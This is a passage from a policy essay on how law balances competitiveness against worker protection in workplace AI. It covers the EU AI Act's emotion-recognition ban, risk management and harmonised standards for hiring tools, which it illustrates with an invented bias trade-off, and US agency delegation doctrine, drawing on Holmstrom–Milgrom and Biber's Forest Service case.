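That distinction is less clear in practice, because an employer could use customers' anger to judge staff. If the software shows that one agent's callers are angry more often than another's, a manager may draw conclusions about that agent without any inference about the agent's emotions. The ban would probably not apply, but the system would be evaluating the agent's performance, which makes it high-risk.

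The Commission's guidelines also permit emotion recognition for training call centre staff, provided that the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect the person's job. *AI at Work* (2025), a briefing by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that this exception does not appear in the Act and lets employers make workers undergo emotion recognition as training. The objection seems right. Article 5 makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and teaching staff to sound friendlier serves neither purpose. The condition is also hard to enforce, because an agent cannot easily find out who has seen the results. The guidelines do not bind courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could reject the exception.

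A camera that detects fatigue in a lorry or forklift driver does not need the safety exception, even though it serves a safety purpose. The Act's recitals classify fatigue and pain as physical states, so detecting them is not emotion recognition and the ban does not apply.

If the camera detected dangerous levels of stress instead, the employer would have to rely on the safety exception and meet the Commission's conditions: strict necessity, safeguards, and no use of the data for anything else, such as assessing performance. Oddly, none of these conditions applies to fatigue data, although a record of when a driver gets drowsy could be just as damaging to a career. The driver has to rely on data protection law, and on the high-risk rules if the employer uses the records to evaluate drivers.

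Small differences in wording also affect the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Commission says that a system recognises emotions if it concludes from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy, but not if it only counts how often a TV presenter smiles at the camera. A supermarket that set its cashiers a smile quota could argue that its system only counted smiles. If that argument succeeded, the ban would not protect the cashiers, though authorities would probably still treat the system as high-risk because it monitors performance.

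### Three objections

Critics of rules like these can point out that lawmakers who regulate AI by use have to know the uses in advance. The EU's 2024 list of banned practices did not mention apps that generate fake nude images of real people. By 2026 the apps were widespread, and the EU had to pass an amendment to ban them.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it covers some new uses without a new law. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a law. Some bans describe an effect instead of a technology, so the ban on manipulation can cover techniques invented after 2024. Under Article 25, an employer who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the legal duties of a vendor, although an authority still has to discover what the employer is doing. But banning a harmful new use that fits none of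 the existing bans requires an amendment.

Exceptions can also bring back the conflict that a ban was supposed to settle. To decide whether monitoring a crane operator's stress is "strictly necessary", someone has to weigh privacy against safety in that workplace, and two inspectors might disagree. But the exception leaves them much less to disagree about. Under open-ended balancing, an employer could argue that the system raises output, reduces theft or pleases customers. Article 5 accepts only life and health as justifications, so competitiveness no longer enters the decision.

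The most serious objection for workers is that everything the bans and minimum protections do not cover is left to the market. Suppose the warehouse software sets one pace for all packers from the volume of orders. It probably falls outside Annex III, because it does not allocate tasks by individual behaviour or monitor or evaluate performance. The AI Act then puts no limit on the pace, even if the packers' injuries double. Replacing the packers with robots would not put the employer in a higher category, because none of the four categories depends on how many jobs a system eliminates.

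The usual reply, which is correct as a description of the law, is that the AI Act was never meant to be the whole of labour law. Employers must still assess health risks under workplace safety law, and Article 2(11) lets any member state cap the pace of work. But this makes a worker's protection depend on where the warehouse is. If no other law limits the pace, the employer can choose option C and comply fully with the AI Act.

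## Balancing left to companies, standards bodies and courts

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so its vendor must do far more to comply than the vendor of software that only sets a packing pace. Much of that work is balancing, or weighing goals against each other case by case with no fixed order of priority. The vendor weighs the goals first. Standards bodies may later narrow the options for the whole market, and authorities and courts can reject the vendor's decision.

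### The vendor judges first

Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management system over the product's whole life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out the steps. The vendor identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, and updates the estimates with data from actual use. It then takes measures that achieve "an appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

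Article 9 doesn't specify who makes the judgment. Since the vendor runs the process, its own staff judge first. Vendors of hiring software and other employment systems certify their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to agree before the sale, though a national authority can disagree later.

Article 9 comes close to a priority rule when it requires vendors to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which sets the limit by what engineers can do rather than what the vendor wants to spend. But this requirement is part of identifying the "most appropriate" measures, and the article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or information. Vendors can therefore argue that cost should weigh heavily in deciding what is "appropriate" and what they can "reasonably" do.

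Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness, meaning the ability to keep working when inputs contain errors. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy and no rule for cases where a more accurate system treats one group worse.

### Two settings for one ranking tool

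As an example with invented figures, suppose a vendor tests its ranking tool on 1,000 past applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The vendor measures accuracy as the share of applicants on whom the tool agrees with experienced recruiters who read the same CVs. It can ship the tool with either of two settings.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 120 of 600 (20%) | 108 of 600 (18%) |
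| Selected from group B | 48 of 400 (12%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| B's rate divided by A's | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |

Both settings select 168 people. Setting 2 gives group B twelve more interviews and group A twelve fewer, and it disagrees with the recruiters on 20 more applicants. Because the total is unchanged, the tool selects ten more people whom the recruiters thought unsuitable and misses ten more whom they thought suitable.

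The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. If the recruiters thought 168 of the 1,000 applicants suitable, a tool that rejected everybody would agree with them 83.2% of the time, more often than either setting does. On the same assumption, setting 1 finds 78 of the suitable applicants and setting 2 finds 68, and an employer probably cares about this comparison. But it still relies on the recruiters' judgments, and if they marked group B down unfairly, some of the decisions counted as setting 2's errors correct that unfairness.

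The Act requires the vendor to do the following:

1. Treat discrimination against group B as a foreseeable risk (Article 9).
2. Examine its data for bias and take appropriate measures against any that it finds (Article 10).
3. Test the tool against "prior defined metrics" and thresholds (Article 9), so that it cannot pick a flattering measure afterwards.
4. State the accuracy in the instructions (Article 15).
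5. Conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable (Article 9).
6. Write it all down in a technical file before the sale.

Annex IV of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists what the technical documentation must contain, including what the system is designed to optimise for, the metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and the decisions about any trade-off between the Act's technical requirements. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies use a simplified form, but it must still cover every element.

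The vendor could do all of this and sell either setting 1 or setting 2. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Of the two settings, only setting 2 would pass that test. EU legislators put no such number in the Act.

A lawyer could use the Act's text to argue for either setting. Setting 2 shows that a smaller gap is technically feasible, which counts against setting 1 under Article 9. The vendor could reply that Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, that Article 9 itself calls for balance, and that ten suitable people would lose out. The argument for setting 2 seems stronger when the loss is only two points. It weakens as the loss grows, and the Act does not specify the point at which it fails.

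How the vendor moves from one setting to the other also matters. Few people would object if it dropped a factor that has little to do with the job, such as gaps in employment. But if it added points for belonging to group B, the correction could itself be unlawful. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

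### Sensitive data and impact assessments

To calculate the 0.60, somebody has to know which applicants belong to group B. Sex is ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion and health data are specially protected, so testing for bias on those grounds conflicts with privacy.

Here legislators made much more of the choice themselves. Article 10(5) originally let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, moved the permission to Article 4a and extended it to employers who use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI. Whoever processes the data must meet the necessity and deletion conditions, restrict access, share the data with no one else and record why other data would not do. The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that the practice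 should remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that phrase.

The extension matters for hiring because the applicants a vendor uses for testing may differ from the people who apply to a particular warehouse. An employer can now check its own applicants for a gap. Article 4a does not require this check, and some employers may prefer to avoid it because finding a gap would create evidence against them.

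Article 27 also requires some users of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them. The assessment covers who is affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the user will do if the harm occurs. A public hospital that uses the ranking tool to recruit nurses has to write one and notify the market surveillance authority. A private warehouse company doesn't, because outside the public sector the duty applies only to companies that provide public services, assess credit or price life and health insurance. Article 27 still allows the hospital to use setting 1 after describing the gap between the groups.

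### How a standard turns the choice into a number

Harmonised standards spare vendors some of the work of defending their own idea of "acceptable" to 27 national authorities. The European Commission described the procedure for creating them in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, private standards organisations write it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it finds the result satisfactory. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law. The EU has worked this way since 1985, with laws that state essential requirements and standards that supply the technical detail.

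For the ranking tool, the detail could be the whole dispute. A committee could write a standard on bias in at least three ways:

- It could require a ratio of at least 0.8 between the groups' selection rates. Setting 1 would then lose the presumption, and the committee would have decided how much accuracy equal treatment is worth.
- It could prescribe the ratio as the measure and leave the threshold to the vendor.
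- It could require only that the vendor choose a measure, justify it and document the result. Both settings would pass.

All three would look like technical specifications. Choosing a measure also means choosing between values, because a committee that compared error rates instead of selection rates might find setting 1 fairer.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the committee's job harder. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a standard on bias could do both, because setting a threshold of 0.8 interprets the word "acceptable", and setting no threshold leaves the choice to the vendor.

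An earlier decision shows that definitions matter as much as numbers. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk is fundamentally different from the AI Act's. International management standards typically define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, the gap between groups A and B is a risk because somebody might sue, whereas under the AI Act it is a risk because of its effect on the applicants in group B.

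The committees have finished one standard so far, which sets requirements for a vendor's quality management system, meaning how the company organises and checks its own work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by CEN-CENELEC, the two organisations that write the AI standards, announced it in July. The Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later the other standards were still in development, as the European Parliament's research service noted. So no harmonised standard yet specifies how to measure a gap like the one between groups A and B, or how large a gap is allowed.

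The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, among other things. If it rejects a finished standard, it could write "common specifications" itself under Article 41, and a public institution would then choose the number. As of its February 2026 reply, the Commission had no plans to write them, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

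### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards. Outsiders cannot easily find out who employs these experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the 143 members it knew of. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a news article about the count, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society.

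The Commission, however, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ mostly in how they classify consultants, who can call themselves independent while working for a software company. Neither figure deserves much confidence, since the Commission admits that it has no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

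Trade unions are represented by the European Trade Union Confederation, which leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups. The EU pays it an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds, not just AI. Consumers' representatives get €1.37 million, and those of small businesses get €1.65 million. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group that is writing the risk management standard. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

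Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the process and that the public has a right to know the experts' affiliations. The Commission answered that the work needs technical expertise, that companies are the standards' main users, and that anybody may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after publication. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the first standard, expects it to bring "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

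Other supporters like the discretion itself. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, welcomes the "vast implementation space" that legislators left to standards and argues that Europe should use it. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more influence, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). More small companies on the committee would dilute the influence of large ones, but they too would sell or use the software.

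Two rulings by the Court of Justice limit the secrecy. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission reads the second ruling as covering only standards whose references it has published, because earlier drafts have no legal effect. That reading is defensible, but it lets outsiders see the threshold well before they can see who argued for it, or why. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

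The defenders have the better case on expertise, since few people outside the industry can write a reproducible test for a ranking tool. But knowing how to measure a ratio of 0.60 gives nobody special insight into whether that ratio is acceptable, so expertise doesn't help with setting the threshold.

### What courts add

The EU treaties favour protection. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which empowers the EU to harmonise national laws for the single market. Article 114(3) requires the Commission to take "a high level of protection" as the basis for proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, and Parliament and Council must pursue the same objective. This requirement applies to lawmakers, not vendors, and does not cover fundamental rights. Article 114(2) excludes rules on the rights and interests of employed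 persons from the harmonisation power, which may help explain why the Act treats hiring software as a product and leaves most labour law unchanged.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects rights that Article 114(3) omits, such as non-discrimination, data protection and fair working conditions. It also protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter does not rank these rights. A law may limit one if it respects the right's essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A court therefore also has to balance, by asking whether the measure serves the aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive, but it must give its reasons in public.

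Courts have gone further in protecting health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), Pfizer challenged the EU's 1998 ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to livestock to speed up growth. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk. In 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that public health must take precedence over economic considerations, and that EU institutions could act before anyone had proved harm, as long as the risk was more than hypothetical.

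The second case, *S.P.C.M. and Others* (C-558/07), concerned REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Its first article lists a high level of protection for health and the environment, free circulation of chemicals, and more competitiveness and innovation as goals. Several companies challenged a duty to register monomers, the building blocks of plastics. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that the duty was proportionate and that its main objective was to protect health and the environment. The judges thus identified a ranking of the goals that the first article does not state explicitly.

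Courts might one day interpret the AI Act in the same way. Its Article 1 has a similar mixture of goals, though it lists the internal market first, whereas REACH lists protection first. In both precedents, companies challenged a protective rule, and the court, which would have intervened only against a manifest error, upheld it. The rulings allow lawmakers to put health first even when it costs companies a great deal, but don't require them to. Neither case involved a company that had judged its own product's risk acceptable.

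The court in *Pfizer* treated the acceptable level of risk as a decision for public institutions, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act initially leaves it to the vendor. This is an argument against the Act's approach, but no court can test it on hiring software until the postponed requirements apply.

A rejected applicant from group B has a more direct route through discrimination law. Under EU equality directives, a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An employer that used setting 1 would have to explain why it needed that setting, with its eight-point gap in selection rates, when a slightly less accurate one had a three-point gap. It might succeed for a job in which a bad hire endangers others. For packers, a two-point gain in agreement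 with recruiters seems a weak justification.

Applicants have difficulty getting the figures. In *Meister* (2012), a woman twice rejected by a German company asked whom it had hired instead. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a refusal to give any could count as evidence of discrimination. Applicants also have no general right to read the vendor's technical file. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it, so a recorded trade-off may matter most in a lawsuit that the vendor never expected.

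### Whether product-safety law can protect rights

Legal scholars disagree about whether the AI Act's method suits fundamental rights. The EU developed it for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery, where a laboratory can measure the load at which a cable snaps. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Almada and Petit (2025), in the *Common Market Law Review*, also doubt that product safety tools are suited to protecting rights.

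There are two strong arguments against protecting rights through product safety rules. First, product safety regulators work with failure rates and accept that some lifts will fail, but a right belongs to each person. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her ethnic origin has been wronged even if this happens to only one applicant in a thousand. Second, the harm often depends on circumstances the vendor cannot see, such as who applies or whether a manager approves every ranking without reading it.

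Defenders can answer that rights law alone has worked badly against software. An applicant rarely learns that a tool ranked her, or that it selected group B at 60% of group A's rate, and even a successful claim usually helps one person. A vendor that has to test before selling can find the gap once, for every employer. Rights law also already involves trade-offs, since courts weigh most rights against other interests. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes a middle position and interprets residual risk through precaution, proportionality and the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". As British courts apply that principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. This would probably require setting 2 for the ranking tool.

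The defenders seem right that testing before sale will reveal gaps nobody would otherwise have noticed, and the critics seem right that the method doesn't determine which gaps to tolerate. If the final standard requires only documentation, an employer using setting 1 could show a judge that its software complied with it. Compliance with the AI Act is no legal defence to a discrimination claim, but the danger is that a judge without technical training might still take it as a sign that experts had examined the 0.60 and found it acceptable, when the standard had only required the vendor to write it down.

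## Leaving the choice to an agency

A legislature that does not want vendors or standards committees to decide how much risk is acceptable can give the decision to a public agency. For the warehouse software, the law might tell the labour inspectorate to set whatever conditions it considers appropriate, having regard to workers' safety and competitiveness. The inspectorate then has delegated discretion, the power to decide how far to serve each goal. It could cap the pace (option B), and with a good enough explanation it could probably also defend a ban (A) or no conditions (C).

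### Why legislators delegate

Justice Elena Kagan argued for delegation in her dissent from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on whether US courts must accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. She begins by noting that Congress cannot write a complete regulatory statute. Sometimes the subject is too specialised, or a problem appears decades after the vote. Sometimes neither side has a majority, and both would rather risk letting the agency decide.

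One of her examples is a law that told two agencies to achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, where aircraft disturbed visitors. Someone had to decide how much of the park must be quiet, for how many hours a day, and therefore how many flights to allow, because nobody could derive those numbers from the phrase itself.

Kagan thinks Congress would usually want the agency to decide, partly because of its expertise. The Food and Drug Administration employs scientists who can judge whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a protein, and few judges could. Agencies also learn from earlier cases, so officials deciding whether the gray squirrels of Washington State are a distinct population can draw on how they treated other species. And unlike judges, an agency reports to a president who answers to voters.

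The inspectorate's ergonomists can estimate how injuries rise with packing speed, but like the experts on standards committees, they have no special knowledge of how much harm is acceptable. The case for letting an agency resolve conflicts between goals therefore depends mostly on its accountability to voters through the president, which is limited because few people choose a president for their position on warehouse software.

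The need to adapt is a stronger argument for leaving the choice to an agency where technology changes fast. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to subsidise phone and similar services for poor and rural customers. It described these services as an "evolving level" that the commission should update as technology advanced, so the commission could change the list without a new statute. The EU, by contrast, had to amend the AI Act to ban apps that generate fake nude images.

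### An agent with two tasks

The main theoretical worry about delegation comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal who gives an agent two tasks but can measure only one. Its running example is a school that pays teachers by test results. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all, so critics of such schemes expect teachers to drop whatever the test omits. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

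If the principal cannot measure task 2 at all, the best reward rate on task 1 is

*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*·*s*·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The symbols mean the following:

- *a* is the reward for each extra unit of measured performance on task 1.
- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on task 1 and on task 2.
- *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it.
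- *C*₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes when the agent does more of the other. It is zero if the tasks are independent, positive if they compete and negative if they help each other.
- *r* is the agent's aversion to risk.
- *s* is the variance of the measure of task 1, or roughly how far luck affects the score.

When every symbol except *C*₁₂ equals 1, the best rate is 0.5 if the tasks do not compete (*C*₁₂ = 0) and 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, if they do (*C*₁₂ = 0.5). If *C*₁₂ stays at 0.5 but the unmeasured task is worth twice as much to the principal as the measured one (*B*₂ = 2), the best rate is zero. The principal should then pay nothing for measured results, however accurate the measure.

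The agent has limited attention, so when the principal pays more for task 1, the agent gives up more in rewards for every hour spent on task 2. The principal cannot pay for task 2 because nobody can see how much of it the agent has done. The only way to encourage it is to pay less for task 1.

With one more assumption, the numerical example shows how much damage a strong reward can do. Suppose the agent gets some satisfaction from both tasks and would do a moderate amount of each without any reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom think teachers do. Let the agent's disutility from efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ be ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − *t*₁ − *t*₂.

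| Reward rate on task 1 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Total value, after the costs of effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

At a reward rate of 1.00, the agent abandons task 2, and the overall result is worse than with no reward. But the principal sees only task 1, where performance has tripled, and might well call the scheme a success.

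Legislatures do not pay agencies by commission. Biber, who applies the model to government, accepts that Congress has cruder tools, such as hostile hearings, budgets and changes to an agency's jurisdiction. The president can block an agency's rules or dismiss its appointees. Because these tools take time, politicians use them rarely and for things they can see. The distortion can appear even when officials are neither lazy nor corrupt and the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress cannot be sure of that and judges the agency by its measurable results.

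### Timber and owls

Biber concludes that agencies will systematically do too little for a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one. His main case is the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Under an 1897 law, its tasks were to protect water supplies and produce timber. Congress added grazing, recreation, wildlife and fish in 1960, and more specific duties in 1976, including keeping a diversity of animals and plants.

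Timber is easy to count, and for many years the Forest Service's planning rules required each forest to set a specific figure for timber sales, while the standards for wildlife and wetlands were much vaguer. Managers judged field staff by whether they could "get the cut out". Some of the computer models the agency used for planning in the 1970s and 1980s required a minimum timber harvest regardless of the effect on other resources. Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s, after Congress had twice widened the agency's goals.

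Meanwhile the Forest Service learned little about its other goals. In the 1970s biologists began to warn that logging old forests in the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl, but the agency was slow to collect data. One historian of the dispute found that its officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", since knowledge could only hinder logging. In 1991 Congress's auditors reported that the agency usually did not carry out the wildlife monitoring it had promised in its plans.

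The case fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The congressional committees that controlled the agency's budget had many members from timber states and pressed for more logging, as did the Reagan administration. Timber sales also funded part of that budget. Perhaps Congress, or at least those committees, wanted timber all along, and the agency correctly understood what its principal wanted. Biber concedes that the causes are "probably overdetermined" and that earlier data on owls might not have changed any decision.

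The best evidence for Biber's explanation is the missing data. Political pressure can explain why officials kept logging, but it explains less well why an agency with a statutory duty to wildlife did not find out how that wildlife was doing. However, the example of a single agency cannot show how common the problem is.

### Why agencies rarely correct this themselves

An agency that suffers from bad measures would seem to have every reason to improve them. Biber gives several reasons why it often doesn't.

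Some goals are hard to measure because they depend on judgement. Surveys of how much land in Utah had wilderness quality, for example, ranged from 3.4 million to more than 9 million acres. Other goals can be measured, but nobody will pay what it costs. In the mid-1980s, a researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in the population of one major bird species in one national forest could cost over a million dollars a year.

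The remaining obstacles are inside the agency. Governments often pay less than private employers, so agencies attract good people with a clear mission, and a clear mission usually favours one goal. They also hire from professions whose training fits that mission. In the 1950s more than 90% of the Forest Service's professional staff were foresters, trained to manage trees for timber. When Congress adds a goal later, the agency has decades of habit and people it promoted for serving the old goal, and both make the new one harder to pursue.

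### What an AI regulator can count

Biber did not study AI, so applying the argument to an AI regulator is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe where measures already exist, as with Canada's target for AI adoption and the approval times that the UK's bank regulator reported under its growth objective. Within a year, an AI regulator could likewise count approvals, investment and the number of companies using AI.

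It would have much more trouble counting harms avoided, because an injury that never happened leaves no record. Whether a job is still decent is partly a matter of judgement, like wilderness quality. Warehouse injuries can be counted, but they may take years to develop, and a rise could come from the software, a busy season or a new shift pattern.

Suppose the inspectorate has to decide on the pace-setting software under its open mandate. If it approves the software without conditions, the approval counts in this year's figures. Imposing a cap requires a trial and delays approval, and nobody can identify the back strains it prevents. Even if its staff care about packers, the inspectorate could gradually drift towards option C through a series of quick approvals.

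The bias can also favor too much caution. If a single spectacular failure would end the agency head's career, the agency may focus on avoiding that failure and overlook the less visible loss of useful products that never reach the market. The Lords committee's complaint about risk-averse financial regulators fits this pattern. An agency overseeing AI could have both biases, with too much caution about accidents that would make the news and too little about slow harms to workers.

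Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that ministers should put less pressure on such an agency to approve software faster while it has no comparable measure of harm. But agencies slow down when nobody monitors them, which delays the benefits of safe software.

### What limits discretion

When Congress delegates a choice to an agency, the US Constitution requires it to supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries. This limit is weak. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the subsidy scheme for phone services by six votes to three, partly because the law specified who should benefit and what kinds of service qualified. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 comment on the case calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. A law that listed competitiveness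 and worker protection without ranking them would probably meet this standard if it also defined which software and employers it covered.

The duty to give reasons has more effect in ordinary cases. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and the agency must show "reasoned decisionmaking". An inspectorate that capped the pace of work in one warehouse but not in an identical one would have to explain the difference, so the duty does more to keep decisions consistent than to protect safety.

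Leaving the choice to an agency also works badly when the agency has no data. In the owl dispute, according to a participant whom Biber cites, officials refused to commit to logging changes because they lacked "adequate data", which the agency had been slow to collect. A judge who relies on the agency's evidence to review a decision may find nothing wrong with the decision.

*Loper Bright* changed who decides what an ambiguous statute means. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge. *Chevron* itself involved a conflict between goals. A clean air law required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere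 in the plant. That reading favoured economic growth, while treating each machine as a source would have favoured clean air, and the Court let the agency choose between them.

In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may consider the agency's view but may not defer to it just because the text is unclear. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress can still expressly delegate decisions to agencies, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts must then determine the boundaries of that power and check the agency's reasoning within them. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) adds that *Chevron* never governed policy choices that Congress had expressly delegated. The doctrine mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable.

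So a drafter's choice of words now matters more. If Congress banned "undue worker surveillance", a phrase from Biden's order on AI, without saying who defines "undue", judges would decide whether counting a packer's scans qualifies. If it banned worker surveillance that the inspectorate, by regulation, defines as undue, the inspectorate would decide, and judges would only check that it stayed within its legal authority.

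Kagan objected that choosing between two workable readings of "stationary source" means choosing between growth and clean air, which judges should not do. The majority answered that interpreting a statute does not become policymaking just because an agency is involved. Kagan seems right about cases like *Chevron*, where the text leaves both readings open. But the majority has a point about coherence, because *Chevron* deference covered even readings that an agency had changed over time, whereas a court's reading normally stands until Congress amends the law. When a statute openly delegates a choice to an agency, a new administration can still reverse that choice if it explains why.

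Courts can also limit agencies through the major questions doctrine. Under it, they doubt that Congress meant to leave a decision of vast economic and political significance to an agency unless Congress clearly said so. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that this doctrine and the end of *Chevron* explain why the Supreme Court seems to be losing interest in stricter limits on what Congress can delegate. An agency that used a general safety power to cap the pace of work in every US warehouse would risk a challenge under the doctrine.

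The president's control over agencies has grown at the same time. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from being fired without cause. It strengthens Kagan's argument that someone accountable to voters stands behind an agency's choices. It also makes it more likely that the meaning of an unranked list of goals will change from one president to the next.

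### Whether open mandates let agencies learn

Defenders of open mandates can reply that Biber describes a Forest Service that was still learning. By the late 1980s and the 1990s, it was giving more weight to goals other than timber. It had hired more women and people from a wider range of professions, and surveys found that a more diverse staff was more likely to favour environmental protection. The 1960 and 1976 laws named the new goals without fixing how much timber to give up for them, so the agency could shift the balance as its staff and knowledge changed. A strict ranking set in 1960 might have locked in a choice made before anyone knew of the spotted owl problem.

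This is a fair reply, but the agency learned slowly and with outside help. It began to learn in earnest more than twenty years after Congress first added wildlife to its goals. Many observers credit lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act, a separate law that works much like a floor because it bars federal agencies from actions that would drive a species to extinction.

Agencies seem to learn quickly about whatever they already measure. The FCC can see how many households subscribe to a service and update its list. The inspectorate would learn just as fast how long its approvals take, but it could go years without learning how the approved software affects packers' backs. If a legislature wants an agency with an open mandate to learn about safety, it could require employers to record injuries and packing speeds before and after installing the software. Biber's remedies include a similar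 demand for better information, and several rely on a second agency to watch the first.

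## Dividing conflicting goals between agencies

A legislature that does not trust one agency to weigh competitiveness against worker protection can involve another. Biber describes three ways to do this. Congress can give the conflicting goals to separate agencies, have one agency comment on another's decisions, or let one agency block another's decisions.

Suppose an economics ministry subsidises warehouse software and also sets the conditions for using it. If the legislature splits the job, the ministry keeps the subsidies and the labour inspectorate alone decides how hard the software may make packers work. If the inspectorate may only comment, the ministry must ask for its opinion but can still allow the software without conditions. If the inspectorate has a veto, the ministry cannot approve software that the inspectorate judges to be below a minimum safety standard.

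### Comments and vetoes in the US government

Biber's main example of commenting is the licensing of hydroelectric dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, for years put quick approval ahead of the environment. In 1986 Congress required it to give more weight to comments from fish and wildlife agencies. The legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, especially when wildlife agencies took part more.

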